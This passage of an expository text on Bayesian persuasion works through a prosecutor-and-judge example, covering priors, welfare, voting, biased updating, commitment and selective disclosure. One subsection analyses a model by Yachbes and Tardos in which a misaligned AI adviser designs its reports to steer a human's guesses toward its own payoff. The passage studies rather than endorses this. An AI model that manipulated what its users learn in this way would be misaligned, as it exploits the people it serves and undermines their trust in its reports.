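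So far the sender has known the receiver's prior. If he doesn't, a tiny error can make his rule fail. Suppose the prosecutor thinks the judge's prior is 0.3, but it is 0.29. Under his usual rule, her posterior after a "guilty" report is 0.488, so she acquits everyone.

*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies a sender who meets the same receiver repeatedly and learns her prior from her actions. Its example is a company that sells access to a language model by the token, can estimate whether a request will succeed, and profits whenever the customer goes ahead. The sender finds the prior by binary search. In the court example, suppose the prosecutor's test flags half of innocent defendants. If the judge convicts on a "guilty" result, her prior must be at least 1/3; if she acquits, it is lower. Each test narrows the range of possible priors. The prosecutor then flags slightly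 fewer innocent defendants than he could if he knew her prior exactly. If he is sure only that it is at least 0.29, he can flag 40.8 percent of innocent defendants instead of 42.9 percent. With 30 percent of defendants guilty, he then convicts 58.6 percent of all defendants instead of 60 percent.

A receiver who realizes that the sender is learning from her actions might act against her immediate interest to mislead him. Li and Lin's algorithm waits a number of rounds before using each action. Because she cares less about later rounds than about the present one, this delay means she rarely gains from misleading him, and when she does, she distorts his estimate only slightly.

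Learning theorists measure such methods by *regret*, which is how much less the sender earns over T rounds than he could have earned had he known the receiver's prior from the start. Li and Lin's method has regret of order log²T, while estimating the prior from the observed frequency of states would give regret of at least order √T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, log²T is about 190 and √T is 1,000. Estimating from frequencies also would not work here, because the receiver's prior is her own opinion and may not match them.

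The sender may also not know how the receiver updates her beliefs or what other information she has. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) considers a receiver who moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. With two states and two actions, a sender who knows neither her prior nor the strength of her bias needs to learn only one number, the point at which she switches actions. A receiver with outside sources that the sender cannot see is harder to learn about. The method in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) has expected regret of order T^(3/4) over T rounds, or roughly 32,000 for a million rounds, so the sender's average shortfall per round still tends to zero.

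### When the two sides start from different beliefs

Li and Lin's receiver may hold a prior that the sender thinks is wrong. Alonso and Câmara (2016) developed a general theory of such disagreement, in which the sender and receiver know each other's priors and neither treats the other's prior as evidence.

When the sender and receiver have different priors, Bayes plausibility still holds under the receiver's prior, but the sender expects the messages to arrive with different frequencies. Suppose the judge's prior is 0.3 and the prosecutor's is 0.1. His best rule is the same as before, since her prior alone determines which messages she will obey. He expects the message "guilty" with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 3/7, so he expects her to convict 48.6 percent of defendants. The limit on how far he can steer her depended on her prior being correct. If his prior is the correct one, she convicts more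 than twice the 20 percent of defendants that p/t would allow for a judge who shared it.

The concave closure still works when the priors differ, with one adjustment. For each state, we divide the sender's prior by the receiver's. We then multiply the payoff at each possible receiver belief by the average of these ratios under that belief, and take the concave closure of the new curve. If the prosecutor's prior of guilt is 0.1 and the receiver's is 0.3, the ratios are 1/3 for guilt and 9/7 for innocence. Their average at a belief of 0.5 is 0.81, and multiplying by the weight of 0.6 again gives 48.6 percent.

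Disagreement also gives the sender a reason to inform or keep quiet that is unrelated to thresholds. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove that if Anne and Bob have different priors, Anne expects information to move Bob's estimate towards her own on average, and more informative evidence to move it further. Bob likewise expects information to move Anne's estimate towards his. In the court example, the prosecutor with a prior of 0.1 expects his own test to lower the judge's average belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.243, but to raise her conviction rate from zero to almost a half.

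A sender whose payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's estimate is indifferent among all rules if the two share a prior. If there are two states and he is more optimistic than she is, he expects the facts to raise her estimate, so he discloses everything. If he is more pessimistic, he expects them to lower it, so he discloses nothing.

With three or more states, even a pessimistic sender can usually gain. Kartik and colleagues' theorem requires that the two priors line up in a regular order and that better messages consistently indicate higher states. A sender can design a test that breaks the second requirement. Suppose a project is worth 0, 1 or 2. The receiver thinks the three values are equally likely, so her estimate is 1. The sender gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so his estimate is 0.8. He expects full disclosure to lower her estimate to 0.8 on average. Instead,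 he commits to a test that reports "strong" when the value is 2, "weak" when it is 1, and either one with equal probability when it is 0. Her estimate becomes 4/3 after "strong" and 2/3 after "weak". She thinks the two messages are equally likely, but he gives "strong" a probability of 0.55, so he expects her estimate to average 1.03.

The sender is less optimistic about the project than the receiver is, but he thinks that if it is worth anything, it is more likely to be worth 2 than 1, and she does not. His test informs her only about which of those two values is more likely, and leaves her probability that the project is worthless at one third. Alonso and Câmara showed that a sender can gain from this kind of disagreement for almost every pair of differing priors, provided there are at least three states and the receiver's action depends on her beliefs only through an average such as the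 project's expected value.

Disagreement can also encourage disclosure. *Slow persuasion* (2019) considers a principal who releases information over time to an agent who has different priors but otherwise shares the principal's interests. If information is valuable and the principal is patient enough, the principal discloses everything, however far apart their priors are. In the paper's climate policy example, if people disagree only because their priors differ, a sufficiently patient planner would always want the research done.

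## Is the receiver worse off for listening?

The judge's average payoff is the share of defendants she judges correctly. With no report, she acquits everyone and is right about the 70 percent who are innocent. Under the prosecutor's best rule, she correctly convicts 30 of every 100 defendants and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right 70 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent under full disclosure.

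Compared with having no report, then, the judge has lost nothing. Compared with the investigation that the prosecutor could have ordered, she has lost 30 correct verdicts in every hundred. (Whether it is manipulation to steer someone without making her worse off is a moral question that her payoff can't settle.)

The judge's payoff also leaves out the defendants' interests. Without a report, 30 guilty people go free. The prosecutor's report leads the judge to convict all of them, along with 30 innocent people. She counts the two kinds of error as equally bad, though the innocent people would consider a wrongful conviction worse.

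A stricter judge, with a threshold of 0.9, also gains nothing from listening. With no report on 300 defendants, she lets 90 guilty people go. Under the prosecutor's best rule, she convicts all 90, along with ten innocent people. She considers ten wrongful convictions as bad as 90 wrongful acquittals.

In both cases the judge is indifferent when she convicts, so the report never leads her to an action she strictly prefers to her default. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the same point about sales, where a firm that can design any product trial captures all the consumers' surplus. The 500 customers who bought the car after the dealer's test drive valued it at 0.8 on average, exactly what they gave up to buy it. Full disclosure would have sold only 300 cars, but each buyer would have gained 0.2.

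The receiver can gain when she has more than two actions to choose from. For example, the judge might be able to acquit, convict on a lesser charge, or convict on the full charge. If the prosecutor values a lesser conviction highly, his best test leaves her indifferent between a lesser conviction and an acquittal, and she gains nothing. If he values it little, he aims for a higher posterior probability of guilt, 0.8. She is then indifferent between the two charges but strictly prefers either to an acquittal, so she is better off than with no report.

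### Why a report cannot hurt a lone rational receiver

A receiver can always ignore a report and do what she would have done without it. If she is rational and understands the report, she acts differently only when she expects to gain.

We can see the same point on a graph. Let U(μ) be her expected payoff when she takes her best action at belief μ. The expected payoff from any single action is a straight line in μ, and U follows whichever line is highest, so its graph is convex. The average height of several points on a convex graph is never below the graph's height at their average position. Her posteriors average to her prior, so her average payoff with a report is never below her payoff without one.

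The judge's expected payoff U(μ) is the larger of μ and 1 − μ, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at 0.5. The prior of 0.3 and the two posteriors the prosecutor induces, 0 and 0.5, all lie on the left arm. Because that arm is straight, her average payoff across the two posteriors, 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, equals her payoff at the prior. Full disclosure would move her belief to 0 or 1, the tips of the V, where her payoff is 1.

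The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result in papers of 1951 and 1953. One reporting rule is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce its messages by adding noise to the other rule's messages, without looking at the state. Blackwell showed that this holds exactly when every rational receiver, whatever her payoffs, does at least as well with the original rule as with the garbling. Silence is a garbling of every rule, and every rule is a garbling of full disclosure, so the judge's accuracy must lie between the 70 percent she gets under silence and the 100 percent she gets under full disclosure. The prosecutor's best rule leaves her at 70 percent.

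Often neither of two rules is a garbling of the other, and then receivers may disagree about which is better. Compare the prosecutor's test with a cautious one that flags 60 percent of guilty people and nobody who is innocent. The cautious test raises the judge's accuracy to 88 percent, so she prefers it. A second judge thinks acquitting one guilty person is as bad as convicting nine innocent ones, so she convicts at any belief of 0.1 or more. Of the 82 people in a hundred whom the cautious test does not flag, 12 are guilty, or about 15 percent, so she convicts everyone, just as she would without a test. The prosecutor's test, which has no value to the judge he designed it for, lets the second judge acquit 40 innocent people without acquitting anyone guilty.

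This protection holds only if the receiver has the right prior, knows the sender's reporting rule, updates by Bayes's rule and controls the decision alone, and if the report doesn't make her lose another source of information.

### How much can she gain from a misaligned adviser?

Yachbes and Tardos asked how much the human can gain in their model of a misaligned AI sender. The state is a string of n bits. The human guesses every bit and gets one point for each correct guess. The AI gets one point for each bit she guesses to be 1, whether or not the guess is correct. The bits might record which of n suppliers are reliable, and the AI might want her to approve as many as possible. When a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, she may guess either.

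Let pᵢ be the prior probability that bit i is 1. With no report she guesses the likelier value of each bit, so her expected score R₀ is the sum, over the bits, of the larger of pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ. Yachbes and Tardos prove that under any rule that is best for the AI, her expected score is at most

(n + R₀)/2,

which is halfway between R₀ and a perfect score. With ten bits that are each 1 with probability 0.3, R₀ is 7 and the limit is 8.5. Since R₀ is always at least n/2, the AI's report can never multiply her score by more than 3/2.

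The proof works by showing that the AI can always secure a fairly high score, which leaves less for the human.

1. For a single bit, add her point for a correct guess to the AI's point for a guess of 1. The total is at most 1 if the bit is 0 and at most 2 if it is 1. Over the whole string, their expected scores therefore add up to at most n + P, where P is the expected number of 1s in the true string.
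2. Suppose the AI draws a decoy string from the prior and shows her the true string and the decoy without revealing which is which. She thinks each is equally likely to be true. Wherever at least one of them has a 1, that bit is 1 with probability at least one half, so she is willing to guess 1. This happens on bit i with probability 2pᵢ − pᵢ².
3. As in court, she cannot guess 1 on bit i more often than 2pᵢ, or more often than always if pᵢ exceeds one half. Let M be the sum of these ceilings. A little algebra shows that the decoy rule gives the AI at least (M + P)/2, so its best rule does too.
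4. Subtracting this from n + P leaves her with at most n − (M − P)/2. Both M − P and n − R₀ equal the sum of the smaller of pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ, so the limit is n − (n − R₀)/2, or (n + R₀)/2.

If the bits are independent, the human gains nothing. A message about one bit gives no information about the others, so the AI can apply the prosecutor's rule to each bit separately. It then reaches its ceiling M, leaving her with at most n + P − M, which equals R₀. Weak dependence helps her only slightly. If every string is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be under independence with the same individual probabilities, she gains at most ηn correct guesses. For 20 bits and η = 0.05, that is at most one extra correct guess.

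Stronger dependence can help the human, because each message has to work on all the bits at once and the AI may not be able to reach its ceiling on every one. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six bits in which the ceiling is 5.8 but the AI's best rule earns it only 5. The human scores 3.1 with no report, and one of the AI's best rules raises this to 3.9. The ratio is 39/31, about 1.26, so the general limit of 3/2 can't be lowered to 5/4. The lowest limit that always holds is still unknown.

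These results limit how much the human can gain but do not guarantee that she gains anything. Her highest score under any rule that is best for the AI is 3.9, but in the six-bit example silence is also one of those rules. Five of the six bits are 1 with probability exactly one half, so even with no report she is willing to guess 1 on all five, which gives the AI its maximum of 5. If the AI chooses silence, she stays at 3.1. Her only guarantee, from Blackwell's theorem, is that she will not fall below R₀.

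### Voters can lose

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that a public report can hurt every member of a group, even though each updates correctly and votes for what she expects to be best. This can happen because a voter who ignores the report can't make the others ignore it.

In their example, three voters decide by majority on a politician's proposal. In each of three equally likely states, a different voter gains 1.1 from the proposal and the other two lose 1 each. With no report, each voter expects to lose 0.3, so all three vote no. With full disclosure, the two losers vote it down. The politician instead commissions a study that identifies one of the two losers, chosen at random. Each of the other two voters now has an even chance of being the winner and expects to gain 0.05, so they both vote yes. The proposal always passes, and each voter's expected payoff before seeing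 the study's result is −0.3, instead of the 0 they would get without the study.

Alonso and Câmara prove that when a proposal can pass without every vote, the voters who strictly gain from the politician's best study are always too few to pass it. If enough voters gained, he could make the study a little less informative and still keep their votes. Under majority rule, at least half of the voters therefore either gain nothing or lose. Under unanimity nobody loses, because each voter can block the proposal whenever she expects it to hurt her.

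Voters can be worse off for listening even if they would all agree once they knew the facts. Suppose a new dam is sound with probability 0.3, and otherwise it floods either the east or the west of a town, with probability 0.35 each. A sound dam is worth 1 to everyone. Anne, in the east, loses 4 if the east floods and 0.5 if the west does. Bob, in the west, loses 0.5 if the east floods and 4 if the west does. Carol lives on a hill and loses only 0.1 in either case. If they knew the dam's condition, all three would approve it if it was sound and reject it otherwise.

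Without a study, Anne and Bob vote the dam down. The politician's best study usually reports that one side of town will not flood. When it reports that the east is safe, the dam is sound one time in three and otherwise floods the west, so Anne is just willing to vote yes, and Carol joins her. When it reports that the west is safe, Bob and Carol vote yes. The dam passes 90 percent of the time, and Anne and Bob each have an expected payoff of −1.05. If the vote had to be unanimous, every favourable message would have to persuade both Anne and Bob to vote yes. The dam would then pass 43 percent of the time, and neither of them would lose on average.

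Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in practice, limited rationality may be the reason. For groups, the voting rule is another possible reason.

### Receivers who misread the evidence

A lone receiver can be worse off for listening if she updates her beliefs incorrectly, though some mistakes help her. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) studies a sender who knows how the receiver errs and designs his report accordingly. Its main results concern receivers who distort beliefs systematically, meaning that the belief they act on depends only on their prior and the correct Bayesian posterior.

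The table shows the effect of several such errors in the court example. In each row, the prosecutor uses the test that serves him best with that judge. Without a report, each judge would acquit every defendant and be right 70 percent of the time.

| How the judge updates | Correct posterior at which she convicts | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Bayes's rule | 0.5 | 60% | 70% |
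| Ends a fifth of the way from the correct posterior to certainty of guilt | 0.375 | 80% | 50% |
| Ends a fifth of the way from the correct posterior to certainty of innocence | 0.625 | 48% | 82% |
| Moves only half of the way from her prior to the correct posterior | 0.7 | 43% | 87% |
| Forgets the prior and starts from even odds | 0.3 | 100% | 30% |

A judge biased towards conviction is easier to persuade, so the prosecutor flags more innocent people and the judge's accuracy falls below what it would be with no report. A bias towards acquittal forces the prosecutor to supply better evidence. De Clippel and Zhang find the same pattern for a consumer, whose actual payoff falls if she is biased in favour of a product but can rise as far as the full-information level if she is biased against it. With too strong a bias against the product, though, no evidence can persuade her and she loses the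 benefit. In court, the prosecutor discloses everything to a judge whose belief always ends up halfway between the correct posterior and certainty of innocence, but a judge with any stronger bias acquits everyone.

The last row is an extreme case of *base-rate neglect*, in which people give too little weight to how common something was before the new evidence arrived. The judge starts from even odds, so the prosecutor can flag every defendant. She learns nothing from the flags and convicts them all. De Clippel and Zhang cite evidence that real judges neglect base rates, although not necessarily to this degree.

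The judge in the fourth row updates like the receiver in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, who acts on a mixture of her prior and the correct posterior. Such a receiver is never worse off than with no report. If she abandons her default action, the new action must be better under that mixture. Since the default was at least as good under the prior, the new action must be better under the correct posterior.

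A more informative report can still make the judge worse off. Suppose the prosecutor splits the message that gives a correct posterior of 0.7 into two messages, with correct posteriors of 0.6 and 0.9. The judge now acquits at 0.6, although conviction is more likely to be right, and her accuracy falls from 87 to 81 percent. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) proves that, of Bayes's rule and all systematic distortions of it, only Bayes's rule ensures that more information never hurts and sometimes helps, whatever the decision.

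De Clippel and Zhang's method also covers a receiver who updates correctly from the wrong prior. Suppose the judge thinks 30 percent of defendants are guilty, but the true figure is 10 percent. With no report, she acquits everyone and is right 90 percent of the time. Under the prosecutor's usual rule, out of every hundred defendants she convicts all 10 who are guilty and about 39 of the 90 who are innocent, so she is right only 61 percent of the time. She still expects to be right 70 percent of the time, so she sees no reason to stop listening.

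Another error is to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the prosecutor's report has five sections that all restate a single test result, and the judge treats them as five independent tests. If the test flags 84 percent of innocent people, she thinks the chance of an innocent person being flagged in all five sections is only 0.84⁵, or about 42 percent, which is low enough for her to convict. The prosecutor wins 89 percent of cases, and the judge decides only 41 percent of cases correctly. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof that with enough such repetition and correlation, a sender can get almost everything he wants.

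### Receivers who misunderstand the rule

A judge may update correctly but be wrong about how the prosecutor produces his messages. If she believes his test is perfect, he can flag every defendant as guilty, and she will convict them all and be right 30 percent of the time. He might have published the true error rate in an appendix she did not read.

The sender may also cause the receiver's misunderstanding. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who can't change the data but can propose a model of how likely the data would be in each state. Receivers find a model more convincing the more probable it makes the data, given their priors. This limits the persuader, because a model that fits the data better moves the receiver's beliefs less.

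In the court example, the prior is 0.3. A model that makes the judge certain of guilt can give the data a probability of at most 0.3, because it must assign the data zero probability if the defendant is innocent. A model that raises her belief only to 0.5 can give the data a probability of up to 0.6. In general, this limit is the prior divided by the belief the persuader wants, the same p/t that capped the prosecutor's conviction rate. If the judge's own explanation gives the data a probability of 0.5, the prosecutor can offer a model that fits the data better and get a conviction, even if the data in fact reveal nothing about guilt.

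### Giving up other sources

A report can also hurt a receiver if she stops looking for information herself. Suppose a just verdict is worth 1 to the judge, and she can establish the truth in any case by giving up 0.1. Without a report, she would investigate every case and average 0.9. If she closes her investigation office because the prosecutor now sends reports, he can use his usual rule, and her average payoff falls to 0.7.

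If she keeps the office open, her payoff rises instead. She would investigate any defendant whose probability of guilt she put between 0.1 and 0.9, and the prosecutor gains nothing from a message that leads her to find out the truth. His best rule now produces posteriors of 0 and 0.9. She convicts a third of defendants and is right 96.7 percent of the time. She never has to investigate, so the office could look unnecessary to someone who saw only its caseload.

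Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, prove that for a broad class of research costs, the receiver does no research of her own in equilibrium, because the sender can provide whatever she would have found. Being able to do research never makes her worse off when there are two states and two actions, but it can when there are more actions.

In their example, the receiver agrees with the sender about the direction in which to act but reacts more strongly to evidence than he would like. Even when research is expensive for her, he makes his report less precise to keep her from taking extreme actions. When research becomes cheaper, a fairly informative report might lead her to investigate further and then take an extreme action, so he tells her less. She still does no research, so she ends up with less information than before.

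## Does commitment restrain the sender or strengthen it?

The prosecutor's commitment looks like a restriction, and a judge might think it protects her. To check, we keep the same court, with 30 percent of defendants guilty and a conviction threshold of 0.5, and change only the rules about what the prosecutor may say.

### The same court under different rules

Under *cheap talk*, the prosecutor knows whether each defendant is guilty and can say anything without proof or penalty. He would call them all guilty, so the judge ignores him and convicts nobody. Kamenica and Lin (2024) note in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that this is the game's only equilibrium outcome.

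Cheap talk can work when the two sides share some interests. The general theory comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982). In their standard example, the best policy is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A politician wants to match that number. Her adviser knows it but wants a policy 0.1 higher. He can't credibly report the exact number, because he would always exaggerate it a little, but he can credibly say whether it is below or above 0.3. She then chooses the middle of the range he reports, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the number is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is halfway between her two choices, so he is indifferent. Below 0.3 he prefers to say "low", and above it he prefers to say "high". If he wanted a policy 0.25 or more above the best one, he couldn't credibly tell her anything.

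Now suppose the prosecutor may be vague but can't say anything false, and can prove guilt only when the defendant is guilty. This is *verifiable disclosure*, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that it can force the sender to reveal everything he knows. Take a seller whose product has a quality of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and a buyer who buys more the higher she expects the quality to be.

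1. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would expect a quality of 2.5. A seller with quality 4 would do better by proving it.
2. Silence would then mean a quality of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a seller with quality 3 would prove it too.
3. Silence would now mean 1 or 2, which average 1.5, so a seller with quality 2 would speak up.
4. Only a seller with quality 1 has no reason to speak, so silence gives him away.

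Economists call this *unravelling*, and in court it takes one step. A prosecutor whose defendant is guilty proves it, so the judge takes anything vaguer as a sign of innocence. She convicts the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty and acquits the rest. This works only if the judge knows that the prosecutor is informed, since otherwise his silence might just mean he has no evidence.

Kamenica and Lin add a case in which the prosecutor can commit to a rule but can't randomize his messages, so he must send the same message about every innocent person. Because there are only two states, guilty and innocent, he can reveal either everything or nothing. He reveals everything, and again gets convictions in 30 percent of cases.

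| What the prosecutor can do | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Say anything (cheap talk) | 0% | 70% |
| Be vague but not lie, when the judge knows he is informed | 30% | 100% |
| Commit to a rule that leaves nothing to chance | 30% | 100% |
| Commit to any rule | 60% | 70% |

Commitment strengthens the prosecutor because it makes his reports credible and lets him choose how informative they are. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other game in which the sender speaks and the receiver then acts can give the sender more. In any equilibrium of such a game, the receiver takes each action with some frequency in each state. Whatever the sender knows in that game, and even if some messages lower his payoff, a committed sender can choose a rule that recommends each action with the same frequencies. The receiver will follow the recommendations, because each action was already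 her best response to every message that led to it. Commitment can therefore match the result of any other game, so 60 percent is the most the prosecutor can achieve by any form of communication.

The judge does best when the prosecutor can't lie and can't commit to a reporting rule in advance. If he can't commit but can lie, she is back to deciding 70 percent of cases correctly.

Some receivers gain when the sender can commit. One is the politician who listens to Crawford and Sobel's adviser. No reporting rule can shift her estimate on average, so the 0.1 gap between their aims lowers the adviser's payoff by the same amount under every rule. His only other loss comes from her imprecision, so he would commit to telling her everything. Her average squared error would fall from about 0.03 under cheap talk to zero. Commitment never makes a sender worse off, but its effect on the receiver depends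 on how the sender wants to use it.

### Treating like cases differently

The prosecutor uses his commitment to treat identical defendants differently. He sends the message "guilty" for three of every seven innocent defendants. Only his commitment keeps him from sending it for the other four as well, which he would want to do once he saw the results.

Kamenica and Lin prove that this is typical. With finitely many states and actions, and leaving aside coincidences in the payoffs, a sender gains from commitment exactly when his best committed rule picks messages at random in at least one state. Suppose instead that the rule gives each state a fixed message. Barring ties, the receiver then strictly prefers her action after every message, so the sender could switch the message in a few cases without changing how she responds to each message. Since the rule is his best, no such switch can help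 him. Each state must therefore already have the message he likes most among those he uses, and he would send the same messages without commitment.

The theorem applies to a school that grades students for employers. If the school gains from binding itself to a grading policy, such as a cap on the average grade, its best policy gives different grades to students who are identical in everything that matters to the school or the employer. If a policy that gives such students the same grade is best, the school loses nothing by leaving grading to its teachers' discretion.

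Kamenica and Lin also calculate how often commitment has no value. With many states and both sides' payoffs drawn at random, this happens in about a quarter of cases with two actions and about one in 27 with three.

Detailed facts can take the place of chance. Suppose every defendant's file carries a number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with guilt, and the prosecutor can prove statements about the file but has no commitment. He proves the statement "this person is guilty or has a number below 3/7" whenever it is true. Half of the people it describes are guilty, so the judge convicts them. He can't prove it about the remaining innocent people, because it would be false. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, the same share as with commitment.

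Titova and Zhang (2025) show in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that a sender using verifiable messages can earn his full commitment payoff if one of his best outcomes under commitment leads to a single, certain action in each state and gives him at least as much in every state as he would get by proving that state. Such an outcome always exists when the receiver has two actions and the state varies continuously.

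That outcome is only one of several equilibria. The judge might treat anything short of proof of guilt as a sign of innocence. The prosecutor would then prove guilt wherever he could, which would make her suspicion correct, and she would convict 30 percent of defendants. Without commitment, the result therefore depends on how she reads a vague statement, whereas a committed prosecutor's rule fixes the meaning of each message in advance.

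### Public tests with private results

The prosecutor can also reach 60 percent with less than full commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a sender who chooses his test in public but sees the result in private, and may then hide some or all of it as long as he doesn't falsify it. They prove that the outcomes are the same as under full commitment. In court, the test returns "guilty" or "innocent". The prosecutor gains nothing by hiding an "innocent" result, because the judge knows he would have shown her a "guilty" one and so assumes that a hidden result was "innocent".

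The prosecutor can't lie here or under plain verifiable disclosure, but he gets twice as many convictions here because the judge knows he has limited what he can learn. Under verifiable disclosure, she knows that he knows whether the defendant is guilty, so she can treat his silence as a sign of innocence. Here, she has watched him order a crude test. She can demand the result, but he has nothing more to disclose.

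The results must still be verifiable. If the prosecutor ordered the test publicly but could announce any result he liked, his announcement would be cheap talk again.

### Tests the judge never hears about

A prosecutor might also run tests in secret and show the judge only the results he likes. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) study a sender who does this. He can't falsify a result, but the receiver doesn't know how many tests he was able to run, which ones he chose or what he is keeping back. They prove that the sender can still get his full commitment payoff in equilibrium if two conditions hold. He must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must have some response that the sender likes no better, in any state, than the actions he would induce under commitment. The second condition always holds for a sender who wants the same thing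 whatever the truth.

Suppose the prosecutor can run one test in half of all cases and two in the other half. He uses the same test each time and shows the judge only one result, choosing a "guilty" one if he has it. The test always flags the guilty. If it also flags about 32 percent of innocent people, a prosecutor with one test gets a "guilty" result for 32 percent of innocent defendants, and a prosecutor with two gets one for 54 percent. On average, 3/7 of innocent defendants get a "guilty" result, so the conviction rate is 60 percent again. Taken at face value, a "guilty" result means a 57 percent chance of guilt, but the judge puts the chance at 50 percent because she allows for tests she may not have seen.

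The secrecy forces the prosecutor to use a better test, but he hides just enough results to cancel the improvement, so the judge learns no more than before.

A receiver can see a result that at face value favours one state and correctly act as if the other is likely, because she takes into account why the sender picked it. This happens in another of Arieli and Stewart's examples, where the sender has three tests. He uses one to learn the truth and never shows it, and uses the other two to obtain a result he can show.

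If the prosecutor sometimes can't run any test, he does slightly worse. The judge must acquit whenever he sees no result, since otherwise the prosecutor would hide every bad one. If no test can be run in 5 percent of cases, 5 percent of guilty defendants go free. The prosecutor can get only as many innocent people convicted as there are remaining guilty defendants, so his conviction rate falls to 57 percent.

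Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) are less optimistic about the sender's prospects in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*. Their motivating example is a drug company that registers some trials in advance but can run others after approval and withhold the findings. They cite DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, who found that only about 41 percent of 4,209 trials reported their results within the year that US law allows. In the paper's model, the sender runs one public test and may then run secret ones, and only he knows how many he can run.

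Whether the possibility of extra tests hurts the prosecutor depends on whether he would ever want to prove more than the public test has shown. In the basic court case he wouldn't, because the judge already convicts after a "guilty" result and proof of guilt couldn't get the prosecutor anything better. Dai and colleagues confirm that he can keep his 60 percent conviction rate in some equilibrium, whatever the judge believes about his capacity for extra tests.

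This changes if the judge can also convict on a lesser charge, at a belief of 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the prosecutor values that verdict highly. His best public test then leads only to lesser convictions. It flags 75 defendants in a hundred, of whom 30 are guilty. But he would still prefer a full conviction wherever he can prove guilt. Suppose he could secretly run a decisive test in half of all cases and produced the result only when it proved guilt. That would take 15 guilty people out of the flagged group. Only a quarter of the remaining 60 would be guilty, and a judge who knew about the secret tests would acquit them. Dai and colleagues prove that in cases of this kind, no equilibrium gives the sender his full commitment payoff for a range of beliefs about his capacity.

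The judge's uncertainty about that capacity is essential. If she knew he could run exactly three more tests, he could run three worthless ones and show her all the results, which would prove he was hiding nothing.

The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they put different limits on what the receiver may believe. Arieli and Stewart let her believe anything after seeing evidence she did not expect in equilibrium. She could respond to conclusive proof of guilt by acquitting, which removes the prosecutor's temptation to look for such proof. Dai and colleagues require her to rule out any state that the evidence rules out. This is more natural for a judge, so the prosecutor's result looks more robust in the simple case than in the case with a lesser charge.

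### Reports that are only sometimes genuine

Commitment can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who announces an official reporting rule that his institution follows only with probability x. Otherwise, he learns the state and chooses the message himself. The receiver knows x but can't tell whether the message she received came from the rule or was chosen by the sender.

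In court, let a laboratory run the announced test with probability x and print whatever the prosecutor wants the rest of the time. When he controls the message, it is always "guilty". If the official test flags a share z of innocent people, the share who get the message "guilty" is

xz + (1 − x).

The judge convicts as long as this is no more than 3/7. The prosecutor can make up for tampering by lowering z, which means announcing a more accurate test. But z can't go below 0, where the condition becomes 1 − x ≤ 3/7, or x ≥ 4/7.

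| Chance that the report is genuine (x) | Innocent people flagged by the best official test | Innocent people who get "guilty" in all | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 28.6% | 42.9% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 4.8% | 42.9% | 60% |
| 4/7 (about 0.571) | 0% | 42.9% | 60% |
| 0.55 | 0% | 45.0% | 0% |

The prosecutor's conviction rate doesn't change until more than three reports in seven are open to tampering, when it falls to zero. At x = 0.55, where 45% of reports are open to tampering, even a perfect official test leaves the judge's belief after "guilty" at 0.488, so she acquits everyone. Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust. They prove that, for a sender who cares only about the receiver's action, such a collapse occurs at some prior and some level of credibility whenever commitment has any value. It rarely occurs at full credibility, so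 small doubts about whether a sender will keep his word usually do him little harm.

The judge is right about 70 percent of defendants in every row, so weaker credibility doesn't help her, but it can help other receivers. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest in her country and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one. A small investment earns 3/4 in a good economy and loses 1/4 in a bad one. The firm invests nothing if it thinks the probability of a good economy is below 1/4, a small amount if it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and a large amount if it is above 3/4.

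With a fully credible bank, the leader's best report leaves the firm's belief at either 1/4 or 3/4. The firm always invests something, and its expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank is independent only two times in three, a favourable message from the same report would no longer be enough for the firm to make a large investment, so the leader asks the bank to reveal the state fully. When she controls the message, she always sends good news, and the firm's belief after good news is exactly 3/4. The firm makes a large investment two times in three and otherwise learns that the economy is bad and stays out. Its expected profit rises to 1/3.

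The firm gains because a credible leader had been hiding some bad news that the firm could have used. Once she is less credible, she has to reveal that news to keep her good news believable. The prosecutor has no comparable news to reveal, since his "innocent" message already reveals innocence with certainty. The firm's benefit disappears if the bank's independence falls below two-thirds, because no report can then bring a large investment, and the firm's profit drops back to 1/4.

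### Departures that nobody can detect

Outsiders often can't watch a sender apply his rule, but they can count his messages. A university publishes how many students get each grade, and anyone can tally a rating agency's scores. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) call a rule credible if the sender would keep it even when he could depart from it freely, as long as the overall frequency of each message stayed the same.

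The prosecutor's rule is credible. He has promised to flag 60 of every 100 defendants, and the judge convicts all 60. If he swapped some guilty defendants for innocent ones, he would still get 60 convictions, and he doesn't care who is convicted. Lin and Liu prove that every reporting rule is credible when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, so publishing the frequencies of his reports gives the prosecutor as much as full commitment would.

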